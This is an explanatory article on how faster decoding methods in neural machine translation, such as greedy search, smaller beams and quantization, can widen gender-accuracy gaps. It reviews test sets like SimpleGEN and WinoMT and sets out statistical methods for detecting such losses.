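# How faster decoding affects the fairness of machine translation: greedy search, smaller beams and quantization

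## How translation models are made faster and what unfair output means

Machine translation systems, which automatically translate text from one language into another, are now neural networks, almost all of a design called the Transformer. Every sentence takes computing time to translate, so companies that translate a lot of text make their models faster. They search through fewer candidate translations, store the model's numbers in fewer bits, or train a simpler network in the first place. Engineers usually accept such a speed-up if the average quality score on a general test set stays about the same.

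In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) asked whether that check is good enough. They looked only at whether a system gives the right grammatical gender to a person whose gender the sentence states, and found that this accuracy dropped faster than the average score. Knowing what a translation model does when it writes a sentence, and which parts of that work a speed-up leaves out, helps explain how this could happen.

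### Writing one token at a time

A translation model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the classic Transformer an encoder reads the whole source sentence at once and turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context. A decoder then writes the translation from left to right. At each step it takes in the encoder's numbers and the tokens written so far, and it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A search procedure picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the decoder again, until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole translation *y* of a source sentence *x* is the product of the steps:

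P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

Most leading systems are now large language models with only a decoder (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026, *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*). They take the source sentence as part of a prompt and continue it with the translation, still generating one token at a time.

Generating the translation takes most of the time, because the model can read all the source tokens in parallel but has to produce the output one word at a time. Each step passes through every decoder layer, and if the search keeps several partial translations, each needs its own pass. The work therefore grows roughly with the number of steps multiplied by the number of decoder layers and the number of partial translations.

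Beam search keeps the *k* most probable partial translations at each step, where *k* is the beam size. Greedy search is beam search with a beam size of 1. It picks the most probable token at each step and never revises that choice. In an invented example, a model translates "That physician is a funny lady" into Spanish. For the first word, it gives the masculine *Ese* ("that") a probability of 0.6 and the feminine *Esa* 0.4. The most probable next word is *médico* after *Ese*, at 0.5, and *doctora* after *Esa*, at 0.9. Greedy search picks *Ese* and then *médico*, for a combined probability of 0.30. A beam of 2 keeps both first words and finds that *Esa doctora* has a higher probability, 0.36, so it gets the woman's gender right. With other probabilities, the wider beam could choose the masculine instead, so the example doesn't show which gender a wider beam favors in real models.

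Quantization stores the model's numbers in fewer bits without changing the search. Using 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, for example, cuts the model's memory use to a quarter and can speed up the calculations on suitable hardware. Engineers can also reduce the work at each decoding step by using fewer decoder layers, sometimes adding encoder layers to compensate, or by using an average attention network, in which the decoder takes a plain average over the words already written instead of a weighted one.

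Renduchintala and colleagues timed each of these on the same English–Spanish model, with a standard test set:

| Change to the model | Decoding time (seconds) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None (6 encoder and 6 decoder layers, beam size 5) | 3,663 | – |
| Average attention network | 3,009 | 18% |
| Greedy search | 2,653 | 28% |
| 10 encoder and 2 decoder layers | 2,242 | 39% |
| 8-bit quantization | 2,116 | 42% |
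| 6 encoder and 2 decoder layers | 1,994 | 46% |

Reducing the number of partial translations from five to one did not make decoding nearly five times faster, presumably because the hardware was already processing the five in parallel.

### Two kinds of unfair output

English marks gender mainly in the pronouns *he* and *she* and in a few nouns such as *lady* or *brother*. Spanish, Italian and German also mark it in the words for most occupations and in the articles and adjectives that go with them, so a translator has to specify a gender that the English noun leaves open. "That physician is funny" doesn't indicate the physician's gender, but "That physician is a funny lady" does. Renduchintala and colleagues put the second sentence through four commercial systems, and all four used the masculine *Ese médico* and then called the same person a *dama* (lady) or a *mujer* (woman). This is an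 error because the translation contradicts its source, and it becomes a matter of fairness when such errors fall mostly on women.

The other kind of unfairness is between languages. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) tested the language model Qwen3-8B quantized to 2 bits per number. Its score on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, fell by about 2 points when it translated from English into Japanese or French, and by about 17 points into Bengali and Malayalam, where its translations were already worse. Averaging the four losses gives 9.5 points, which hides this gap. Two bits is an extreme setting, since most cautious engineers start with 8.

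Gender errors have two sources that are easily confused. A masculine default is a tendency to use the masculine form whatever the job. An occupational stereotype is a tendency to use the form that fits the job's image, so that a housekeeper is translated as feminine even when the source sentence uses *he*. Both tendencies favor the wrong, masculine form for a female mechanic, but for a male nurse the default favors the correct masculine form while the stereotype favors the feminine.

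Figures from Manna and colleagues for English to Italian show the effects of both stereotype and a masculine default. Each of their sentences names an occupation and uses a pronoun to make the person's gender clear. Llama 2, a general-purpose model from Meta, got the gender right for 90% of men in stereotypically male jobs and 70% of men in stereotypically female ones. For women, it was right for 40% in stereotypically female jobs and 10% in stereotypically male ones. Stereotype alone wouldn't explain why the model was more accurate for men in "men's jobs" than for women in "women's jobs", and a masculine default alone wouldn't explain why the job made a difference. TowerInstruct, a descendant of Llama 2 with extra training for translation, was right for 41% of women in stereotypically male jobs, though it was somewhat less accurate for men than Llama 2.

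When *he* or *she* in the source is replaced with *they*, the source no longer determines a correct gender, so the translation shows the model's default. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested three translation-tuned models this way in four target languages, in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, and got masculine forms between 69% and 93% of the time. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) similarly found that, in translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, every system tested leaned towards masculine forms for occupations, more strongly for some occupations than for others.

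A strong default doesn't necessarily mean many errors, though. TowerPlus had the strongest masculine default of the three translation-tuned models, but it was also the best at following a stated *he* or *she*, getting both versions of a sentence pair right in 64% to 87% of cases, depending on the language. It seems to start from the masculine and switch to the feminine when the sentence indicates a woman. In the same study, switching off up to 20 of the attention heads (the parts of the network that carry information from one word to another) that respond most to the pronoun made the feminine forms much worse and hardly changed the masculine ones. Deleting hand-picked heads is much more targeted than rounding every number a little, so this is not evidence about any speed-up. It does give a reason to worry, because if the feminine depends on a correction and the masculine doesn't, general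 damage to the network could well harm translations about women more.

None of the errors described so far, apart from the losses at 2 bits, came from a speed-up. In the English–Spanish model that Renduchintala and colleagues started from, before they made it any faster, men in stereotypically male occupations got the right form 88% of the time and women in the same occupations 42%. Nor has the trouble gone away with newer models. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the best systems still struggle with gender choice and agreement in some language pairs. The bias that a speed-up adds is the change in the gap:

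added bias = (men's accuracy − women's accuracy) after the speed-up − (men's accuracy − women's accuracy) before it

Suppose a speed-up lowers accuracy from 88% to 86% for men and from 42% to 36% for women. The gap widens by 4 points, from 46 to 50. Both accuracies need to be reported along with the gap, because a speed-up that lowers both by 6 points leaves the gap unchanged but still leaves women worse off. A speed-up can also look harmless when the model already gets almost every woman wrong, because its accuracy for women can't fall much further.

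### What a wrong gender costs

*What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much unfair output matters to people who can correct it. The researchers gave 88 people, most of them professional translators and the rest high-school students, Google Translate output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. They asked participants to fix whatever was essential and to make sure that the translation referred to the person in each sentence as a woman or as a man, depending on the condition. There were six such trials with 250 sentences each. Different participants edited the feminine and masculine versions of each sentence, so nobody had already seen the sentence they were editing. Each participant worked in both conditions, in varying order.

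Putting a set of 250 sentences into the feminine took 2 hours and 27 minutes on average, a little over twice the 1 hour and 8 minutes needed for the masculine. Savoldi and colleagues also say the feminine needed four times as many edits, but their overall averages of 12.7 and 4.0 edits per hundred words give a ratio of 3.2. The students, who changed little besides gender, needed 2 hours and 8 minutes for the feminine and 29 minutes for the masculine.

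However, most of those sentences did not state the person's gender. In those cases the masculine output was a guess that happened to suit the men, so the extra work measures the effect of defaulting to the masculine. In the one trial where the English specified the person's gender, with *she* or *he*, the feminine versions took 36% more time and 58% more edits than the masculine ones. These figures are much smaller than the headline figures, and they better indicate how much extra work the "funny lady" type of error causes.

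Either the client or the translator bears the cost of the extra editing that feminine translations need. For a text of about 5,600 words translated into Italian, Savoldi and colleagues put the price at €203 for the feminine version and €177 for the masculine if the translator charges by the amount of editing. If the translator charges by the word, both versions cost €177 and the translator does the extra editing unpaid. The study covers one system and no speed-ups, so it doesn't show how a faster model would affect these costs. It does suggest that the usual automatic scores would be a poor way to measure that effect, because the difference in score between the feminine and masculine versions of a sentence correlated only weakly (about −0.19) with the difference in editing.

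### How engineers judge a speed-up today

The comparison used BLEU, long the standard metric in the field. BLEU counts the words and short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation, and it penalizes output that is too short. A gender error such as *médico* for *médica* lowers the score about as much as a harmless synonym does. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings. It compares the translation with both the source and a reference. Quality-estimation metrics such as CometKiwi need no reference, so they are useful for new text. Google's MetricX has versions with and without a reference, and it counts errors, so lower scores are better.

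Researchers disagree about how far to trust these scores. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), Kocmi and colleagues found that one system ranked first on the automatic scores in all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human judges. Cohere's developers concluded in *North Small Translate* (2026) that MetricX and a relative of COMET no longer track human judgment well, and used a strong language model to grade translations.

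WMT also runs the field's main public contest for smaller and faster translation models. The criteria for the latest round were translation quality, model size and speed (WMT, 2026). Contestants in the main track had to compress Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and could translate from Czech into German, from English into Chinese and from English into Egyptian Arabic. The organisers ran every entry on the same type of graphics processor. In *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*, Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026) report that quantization shrank the model from 22.7 GiB to between 6.0 and 6.6 GiB and that the fast entries ran about 7 to 10 times faster, with any differences in translation quality within the noise of the quality-estimation scores. No other quality scores were available because the reference translations were still secret.

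Those two headline figures belong mostly to different systems. The fastest of the near-lossless entries used 8-bit floating-point numbers and took up 10.7 GiB. On CometKiwi's scale of 0 to 100, it scored 56.2, 76.7 and 61.0 in the three directions, against 56.3, 77.0 and 61.5 for the original. Much of its gain in speed probably came from better software for running the model. Gowda (2026) reports in *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank*, his paper on this entry, that on his own software the original model produced 4,486 tokens per second and the 8-bit version 6,094, only 36% more. A plain 8-bit version that the organisers made with a common software library ran at about half the speed of the original. The source of the speed matters for side effects because better software runs nearly the same arithmetic and should leave the translations nearly unchanged, whereas quantization changes the numbers used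 in that arithmetic.

The organisers did not measure gender accuracy or any other aspect of fairness. They listed the three directions separately, so a loss confined to one of those languages would have been visible. German, Egyptian Arabic and Czech all mark gender. A Czech source often indicates the gender needed in German, but English into Egyptian Arabic is the sort of direction in which a woman may be translated as a man, as in the example of the funny lady.

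Whether average quality held depends on the metric. Gowda compared the original model with one that had 4-bit weights on 1,121 passages, resampling the test set at random 4,000 times. The original scored higher in every sample on MetricX, in 59% of samples on COMET, and in 41% on another quality-estimation metric. The compressed models did better than the original on some passages and worse on others, and the differences largely cancelled out.

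Gains and losses that cancel out are harmless if the losses fall at random, but may not be otherwise. For example, a hypothetical test set has 1,000 sentences, 20 of them about women in stereotypically male jobs. A good translation scores 85, and a wrong gender takes off only 5 points because it affects just a word or two.

| | Original model | Faster model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the 980 other sentences | 85.00 | 85.05 |
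| Women given the right gender, out of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Mean score of those 20 sentences | 82.50 | 81.00 |
| Average quality score, all 1,000 | 84.95 | 84.97 |

Accuracy for these women has fallen from 50% to 20%, but the average has risen. Without the tiny improvement elsewhere, the average would have fallen by 0.03. The WMT organisers let systems share a rank if their CometKiwi scores were within about 0.1 of each other.

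## Building a test that shows whose gender is mistranslated

To show a loss that the average hides, a test needs hundreds of sentences about women in stereotypically male jobs, and the same sentences about men for comparison. Renduchintala and colleagues built such a test, SimpleGEN, for their study of speed-ups.

### How SimpleGEN works

The sentences come from templates with one slot for an occupation and another for a word that indicates the person's gender. For example, "That mechanic is a funny guy!" and "That mechanic is a funny lady!" share a template. In other templates, the gendered word is a pronoun or names a relative, as in "My sister is a physician". The sentences are at most 12 tokens long and have simple grammar, so gender errors can't be attributed to a complicated source sentence.

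The researchers used US labor statistics to choose 18 occupations. Men are the majority in eleven (director, engineer, truck driver, farmer, laborer, mechanic, physician, president, plumber, carpenter and groundskeeper) and women in seven (clerk, designer, hairdresser, housekeeper, nanny, nurse and secretary). There are 34 templates, counting versions with *a* and *an* as one. Filling them with every gendered word they allow gives 74 sentences about men and 74 about women for each occupation. That makes 814 sentences about each gender for the male-stereotyped occupations and 518 about each for the female-stereotyped ones.

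A sentence that identifies the person as a man is a male context, and one that identifies the person as a woman is a female context. A sentence is pro-stereotypical if the stated gender fits the stereotype of the occupation, as with a male mechanic or a female nurse, and anti-stereotypical if it contradicts the stereotype. SimpleGEN has 1,332 sentences of each kind.

The test scores each translation using a small bilingual dictionary that lists the masculine and feminine translations of each occupation. A translation is correct if it contains a form of the right gender, incorrect if it contains one of the wrong gender, and inconclusive if it contains neither. For "That physician is a funny lady!", *Esa médica es una mujer feliz* counts as correct even though *feliz* means "happy", because the test checks only the occupation. A translation with *medicación* ("medication") instead of *médica*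 is inconclusive.

### The models in the 2021 study

Renduchintala and colleagues trained models to translate from English into Spanish and into German. They used seven combinations of encoder and decoder layers: the standard 6 and 6, three that move layers from the decoder to the encoder (8 and 4, 10 and 2, 11 and 1), and three that only remove decoder layers (6 and 4, 6 and 2, 6 and 1). They built each combination with and without an average attention network, giving 14 designs. They ran each design with and without 8-bit quantization and with beam sizes of 5 and 1, giving 56 settings per language direction. Each result is the average of three training runs with different random seeds.

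A full grid like this lets a researcher compare settings that differ in only one respect. The paper gives figures for only a few settings and shows the rest as points on a scatter plot. On the ordinary test sets, the unaltered model had BLEU scores of 33.2 for Spanish and 27.2 for German.

| Occupations with the correct gender (%) | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|
| Men in male-stereotyped occupations | 88.2 | 74.2 |
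| Women in male-stereotyped occupations | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| Men in female-stereotyped occupations | 48.1 | 52.3 |
| Women in female-stereotyped occupations | 69.4 | 57.5 |
| All pro-stereotypical sentences | 80.9 | 67.7 |
| All anti-stereotypical sentences | 44.2 | 39.7 |

### Getting two gaps from four numbers

The paper reports the stereotype gap, which is accuracy on pro-stereotypical sentences minus accuracy on anti-stereotypical ones. It doesn't report the gender gap between men's and women's accuracy, but the four groups contain all the information needed to calculate it. Let A be men's accuracy minus women's in the male-stereotyped occupations, and B the same difference in the female-stereotyped ones. Then

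gender gap = (814 × A + 518 × B) / 1,332

stereotype gap = (814 × A − 518 × B) / 1,332

B has a minus sign in the second formula because the stereotype favors women in those occupations. For Spanish, A is 46.5 points and B is −21.3, so the gender gap is 20.1 points and the stereotype gap is 36.7. For German, A is 42.6 and B is −5.2, so the gender gap is 24.0 and the stereotype gap is 28. The Spanish model therefore relies more on stereotypes, while the German model has a larger overall bias against women.

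A speed-up can affect the gender gap and the stereotype gap differently. If women in male-stereotyped occupations lose 5 points and nothing else changes, both gaps widen by about 3 points. If women in female-stereotyped occupations lose 5 points instead, the gender gap widens by 1.9 points and the stereotype gap narrows by 1.9. An engineer who watched only the stereotype gap would record an improvement, even though the model now mistranslated more women in jobs such as nursing. Greedy search did move the two gaps in opposite directions in German. If women lose 5 points in every occupation, the gender gap widens by the full 5 points and the stereotype gap by only 1.1.

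The gender gap also depends on the mix of occupations. Giving the two groups of occupations equal weight would reduce it to 12.6 points in Spanish and 18.7 in German. Neither weighting is the correct one, but a comparison between a slow and a fast model has to use the same weighting for both.

Renduchintala and colleagues mostly report losses as a percentage of the starting value and compare them with the percentage loss in BLEU. This makes a group with lower starting accuracy look worse hit than another group that lost the same number of points. A loss of 4 points is 5% of an accuracy of 80 but 10% of an accuracy of 40, although in both cases four more people in a hundred get the wrong form. BLEU and accuracy also measure different things, so "gender accuracy fell faster than BLEU" is hard to interpret as a ratio. It is safer to report the loss in percentage points for each of the four groups.

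### When "not correct" doesn't mean misgendered

The study's scoring has three outcomes, but its tables give only the percentage correct. A fall in that percentage can mean that the faster model misgenders more people, or that it more often produces a word the dictionary doesn't contain. In this invented example, two fast models lose the same 4 points for different reasons:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Inconclusive | Correct among recognized |
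|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44% | 46% | 10% | 48.9% |
| Fast model that misgenders more | 40% | 50% | 10% | 44.4% |
| Fast model that garbles more words | 40% | 42% | 18% | 48.8% |

Both fast models are worse than the original, but only one has become more biased.

Inconclusive results can be common. *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (Renduchintala and Williams, 2021), a follow-up with a different test set, reports all three outcomes for M2M-100, a multilingual model. Into German, 73% of the occupations had the correct gender, 26% had the wrong one and 1% were inconclusive. Into Spanish, the figures were 61%, 21% and 17%. Among the occupations with a recognizable gender, the model was right 74% of the time in both languages, so the 12-point gap in correct translations comes from the inconclusive results. Renduchintala and Williams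 traced most of these to mistranslations, and noted that it would also be an imbalance if the mistranslations affected one gender more than the other.

This undermines the 2021 study's claim that accuracies of 44.2% for Spanish and 39.7% for German on anti-stereotypical sentences are below chance. Chance is 50% only if every result is either right or wrong. If more than 11.6% of the Spanish results were inconclusive, correct forms outnumbered incorrect ones, and the follow-up's 17% shows that such a share is plausible. For German, the threshold is 20.6%. The claim is more secure for women in male-stereotyped occupations in the German translations, where accuracy was 31.6%, because more than a third of the results would have to be inconclusive for correct forms to equal incorrect ones.

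### Mistakes in the templates and the dictionary

SimpleGEN needs repair before reuse. Ten of the 74 sentences for each occupation and gender lack the word *as*, for example "She works a nurse" and "These women work hard nurses". One template is grammatical only for women, because "That nurse chooses her words very carefully" becomes "chooses him words" for a man. In eleven sentences, including that one, the grammar doesn't require the pronoun to refer to the person whose occupation is named. Most readers of "When the plumber arrived, everyone applauded her" will take *her* to mean the plumber, but it could mean somebody else, and then translating *plumber* as the masculine *plomero* is not a mistake. Renduchintala and Williams avoided this ambiguity in their later test by generating sentences from a small grammar that rules out other readings, for instance by using *herself*.

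The printed dictionary has errors as well, which matter if the scoring program used it as printed and matched whole words:

| Occupation | Dictionary entry | What happens to a right translation |
|---|---|---|
| mechanics (Spanish) | *mecánicas* as masculine, *mecánicos* as feminine | Scored as incorrect, while the wrong gender is correct |
| physician (Spanish) | only *médico* and *médica* | *Doctor* and *doctora* are inconclusive |
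| physicians (Spanish) | the singular *médico* as masculine plural | *Médicos* is inconclusive |
| truck drivers (German) | the feminine *Lastwagenfahrerin* as masculine | *Lastwagenfahrer* is inconclusive |
| engineers (German) | *Ingenieuren* and the misspelled *Ingenieurinnin* | *Ingenieure* and *Ingenieurinnen* are inconclusive |
| nanny (German) | *Kinderbetreuer* and *Kindermädchen* | *Kinderbetreuerin* is inconclusive |

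The paper's text lists *doctora* as an accepted translation of "physician", so the program may have used a better dictionary than the printed one.

Most of these mistakes have little effect on a comparison between a fast and a slow model. If both models write *Lastwagenfahrer*, both lose the same point and the difference between their scores stays the same. A mistake distorts the comparison only if the speed-up changes how often it affects the model's score. The missing synonyms are the most likely to cause this, because a speed-up can easily change a model's choice from *médica* to *doctora*, and the test would count that harmless change as a loss of accuracy for women. The broken sentences may also matter, because a slightly degraded model may translate bad English less well, and the test would then measure a weakness that ordinary users seldom encounter.

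The swapped Spanish plural has the opposite effect and can hide harm. If a speed-up made the system translate female mechanics as male, the score would rise. Only 22 of the 74 sentences are plural, so even if all of them changed, accuracy in female contexts would rise by 1.7 points when it should fall by 1.7. That is the worst case for one word, but some speed-ups have effects that are no larger.

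Blind review by a speaker of the language deals with most of this. The reviewer judges every inconclusive translation from both models, shuffled together, without knowing which model produced which. The new words are added to the dictionary, and both models are scored again. Separately reporting coverage, the share of translations with a recognizable form, also helps. Savoldi and colleagues checked coverage this way when they chose sentences for their editing study, because errors and synonyms often keep the expected gendered word out of a translation.

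### WinoMT and the problem of unknown genders

The most widely used test of this kind is WinoMT, which Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. It has 3,888 English sentences, nearly all with two people and a pronoun, such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". To translate *doctor* correctly, a model has to link *her* to the doctor. Renduchintala and colleagues criticize this design for forcing the model to guess. That is somewhat unfair, since people agree about 95% of the time on who such pronouns refer to, but the sentences are harder than SimpleGEN's. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* also had to correct grammatical and logical errors in the original sentences.

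WinoMT finds the gender of a translated occupation without a dictionary. One program aligns the words of the source and the translation to find the occupation, and another analyzes the form of that word to find its gender. This makes the test easy to extend to new languages, and synonyms don't affect it. Stanovsky and colleagues found that its results agreed with native speakers' judgments 87% of the time, compared with 90% agreement among the speakers themselves. However, the analysis checks only gender, not meaning. Renduchintala and Williams, who used the same approach, give the example of "My sister is a carpenter" translated with the non-word *carpenteria*, which counts as correct because it looks feminine. If a speed-up mangles words, this test could therefore miss errors that a dictionary check would catch.

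The program can't always determine a word's gender. The Hebrew words for a male and a female baker are spelled the same, and the French and Italian article *l'* is used for both genders. When the program finds no gender, it returns "unknown", and the researcher has to decide how to score the result. Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, considered two options. Leaving out the unknowns gives each system a different test set, and counting them as errors lowers a system's score because of the program's failures. They chose to count them as errors, as WinoMT does. On average this made little difference, since only 1% to 2% of the Czech, German and Polish results were unknown, at similar rates for men and women, though about 13% of the Russian results were.

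The average number of unknowns is less reassuring for speed-ups. The Czech system with the lowest BLEU score had 248 unknowns, against an average of 90, so unknowns increase as translation quality drops. Faster models are often slightly worse, and if unknowns counted as errors, that drop in quality would lower a model's gender accuracy even if it misgendered no additional people.

Counting translations with an unknown gender as errors can also hide a difference between models. Manna and colleagues found that the Italian gender was unknown in 9.4% of Llama 2's translations and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's. The models' accuracies were 48.9% and 58.6%, a gap of 9.7 points. Among occupations whose gender was recognized, they were 54.0% and 67.2%, a gap of 13.2 points. The cleanest test of a speed-up compares only the sentences whose translations have a recognizable gender both with and without it,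 and reports separately how many sentences were excluded and whether they were about men or women.

More careful word lists reduce the problem. Kocmi and colleagues first looked up each word in a list of known Czech or Polish forms and used the automatic analysis only for the rest. This brought agreement with human judges to 96.3% for Czech and 98.8% for Polish. A language model can also find the occupations in the translations. In the Basque study, Claude 4 Sonnet did this correctly in 95.5% of the cases that the researchers checked by hand.

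WinoMT's published gender gap is a difference in F1 scores, not the difference in accuracy defined above. For men, F1 combines the share of men who got masculine forms with the share of masculine forms that belonged to men. A model that gave everyone masculine forms would have a gender gap of 100 points in accuracy but only about 67 in F1, so the two kinds of figures shouldn't go in the same table.

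### Does the model use the pronoun at all?

A model that translates every nurse as a woman gets the gender of all female nurses right without using the pronoun. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) proposed minimal-pair accuracy to expose this. The metric uses pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in *he* or *she*, and counts a pair as correct only if the model gets the gender right in both. For example, in the Italian translation of "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", the librarian has to be *la bibliotecaria*, and when *she* is replaced with *he*, *il bibliotecario*.

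The scores are far lower than ordinary accuracy. These are for English to Italian, with the three decoder-only models from the later paper by Manna and colleagues:

| Model | Design | Ordinary accuracy | Minimal-pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | encoder–decoder | 42.6% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 (600 million parameters) | encoder–decoder | 57.0% | 30.2% |
| mBART | encoder–decoder | 60.9% | 38.5% |
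| Llama 2 | decoder only | 48.9% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | decoder only | 47.4% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | decoder only | 58.6% | 36.7% |

TowerPlus scores 64% to 87%, well ahead of all of these. OPUS-MT would be a poor model for testing a speed-up, because its scores are already so low that they could not drop much further.

SimpleGEN's sentences also come in pairs about a man and a woman, so it would be easy to calculate minimal-pair accuracy for the 2021 models from their translations. The published percentages only give upper and lower limits for it. For male-stereotyped occupations, the Spanish baseline translated 88.2% of the male contexts and 41.7% of the female ones correctly, so it must have got both sentences right in between 29.9% and 41.7% of the pairs. With the other occupations included, the range is 25% to 44% for Spanish and 7% to 40% for German. A speed-up could therefore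 lower minimal-pair accuracy a lot within those ranges without changing the published percentages.

Minimal-pair accuracy doesn't show who was misgendered in the failed pairs, so it works best alongside the four groups. For five of the six models in the table, most of the successful pairs involved female-stereotyped occupations (82% for OPUS-MT). These models can translate "housekeeper" as masculine when the text refers to a man, but they seldom translate "mechanic" as feminine when it refers to a woman.

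### Letting another model judge

Contrastive conditioning needs no dictionaries or word analysis. A second translation model, the evaluator, receives the translation and two versions of the source that state the gender, for example "the female physician" and "the male physician". It calculates how probable the translation is given each version. The translation counts as correct if it is more probable given the version with the right gender. Because the translation is the same in both calculations, any general bias the evaluator has toward masculine words largely cancels out.

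*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) applied the method to WinoMT sentences translated from English into Swahili, Igbo and Bambara, with NLLB-200 as the evaluator. These languages are an odd choice because none of them marks masculine and feminine the way Spanish does. When a translation doesn't indicate the person's gender, or leaves out the occupation, the evaluator still has to pick one version, and its choice is close to random. Because the method doesn't separate these inconclusive cases from the rest, it is more useful as a secondary check than as the main score. The evaluator should also be a different model from the one being tested, since a model might score its own mistakes as correct.

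Another option is to look at the probabilities that the tested model assigns. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) illustrates this with the Spanish articles that a model could write before "protester", the feminine *la* and the masculine *el*. If quantization lowers the probability of *la* from 0.9 to 0.6 in a sentence about a woman, the translation stays the same, but the model has come closer to an error. Comparing the probabilities of whole translations was much less informative, with values of 0.00 or 0.01 for every model tested in the paper, so the measurement has to focus on the words that carry the gender. This method can't show the effect of greedy search, because greedy search and beam search use the same probabilities and differ only in how they choose a translation from them.

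### How small a difference can the test detect?

A percentage from a limited number of sentences is partly luck. The standard error is the typical size of that luck. With 44.2% correct on 1,332 sentences it is

√(0.442 × 0.558 / 1,332) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 points.

The standard error of the difference between two models scored on separate sets of sentences would be about 1.9 points, so the difference would have to reach almost 4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. This estimate is too pessimistic in one way and too optimistic in another.

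Treating the two models' results as independent is too pessimistic because both models translate the same sentences, and a hard sentence is hard for both. The sentences on which they agree don't show which is better. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the disagreements. Suppose the original model is correct on 589 of the 1,332 anti-stereotypical sentences and the fast one on 549, a drop of 3 points. They disagree on 134 sentences, with only the original correct on 87 and only the fast model correct on 47. If the speed-up had no effect on accuracy, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 87 or more heads in 134 tosses is about 4 in 10,000. If we ignored the pairing, we would put the chance of such a drop at about 6% and dismiss it as noise.

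If there is no real effect, the standard error of the drop is the square root of the number of disagreements, divided by the number of sentences, or 0.9 points here. A test like this has an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of about 2.2 points. For women in male-stereotyped occupations alone, with 814 sentences and the same 10% of disagreements, the drop would have to be 2.8 points to give the same chance of detection. Kübler and colleagues also point out that even changes that should make no difference in theory, such as a different batch size, flip some answers through rounding errors. It's therefore worth running the original model twice under slightly different conditions to measure how often its answers change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, in which the true difference is known to be zero.

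The calculation is too optimistic because it treats the sentences as unrelated. A model that can't produce the feminine of "plumber" will fail on nearly all 74 sentences about female plumbers, and the last 73 failures add little information. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for such clusters and reports that the correct standard error on three common tests was between 1.1 and 3 times the naive one. For the anti-stereotypical sentences of SimpleGEN, a modest correlation of 0.1 between sentences with the same occupation would raise the standard error from 1.4 to 3.9 points. Sentences from the same template are related too, though probably less strongly.

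The two corrections can be combined. Each translation scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. For each pair of sentences, one about a man and one about a woman, the man's lead is his score minus hers. The bias that the speed-up added is the average increase in this lead with the fast model, over all 1,332 pairs. To estimate the uncertainty, eleven occupations are drawn at random from the male-stereotyped ones and seven from the female-stereotyped ones, with repeats allowed in both groups, and the average is recalculated from all their sentences. After several thousand draws, the range containing the middle 95% of the averages is a confidence interval. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles paired and clustered comparisons like this for a table of scored items.

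With so few occupations, the interval tends to be too narrow. A useful check is to recalculate the average for all 262,144 combinations of keeping or reversing the sign of each occupation's total change. If hardly any of these averages are as large as the real one, a few unlucky occupations are unlikely to explain the result.

Whether to group by occupation depends on the claim. If the claim is that a speed-up harms women in male-dominated jobs in general, the eleven jobs serve as a sample of all such jobs, and the wider interval from grouping by occupation is the right one. A company that only cares about the job titles in its own documents can test exactly those titles and group by template instead.

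None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. An engineer can run the same trained network with beam search and greedy search, or with and without quantization, so pairing the results removes most of that variation. But an average attention network or a shallower decoder needs a new training run, and even two runs of the same design can differ on many sentences. The 2021 study averaged over three runs but did not report how much they varied, so small differences between its architectures are hard to interpret.

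Adding occupations to the test reduces the standard error more than adding templates. With the same correlation of 0.1, doubling the number of occupations would lower it from 3.9 to 2.8 points, while doubling the number of templates would lower it only to 3.8.

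## Testing greedy search and smaller beams

Reducing the beam size is the easiest speed-up to test, because an engineer can do it without retraining or converting the model. Renduchintala and colleagues found that switching from a beam size of 5 to greedy search cut decoding time by 31% for German and by about as much for Spanish, while BLEU fell by half a point for each language. Only the search differs, so any change in gender accuracy must come from it.

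### How a wider beam can recover the feminine

At each step, beam search extends every partial translation it has kept with every token in the vocabulary. With a beam size of 5 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that makes 160,000 candidates. The program ranks them by the probability of the whole partial translation and keeps the best five. A candidate that reaches the end marker goes onto a list of finished translations, the n-best list, and when the list is full the program outputs the highest-scoring one. Programs add logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying tiny numbers, and many adjust the total for length, because short translations would otherwise have an advantage. Larger beams bring diminishing returns, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives 2 to 5 as usually sufficient.

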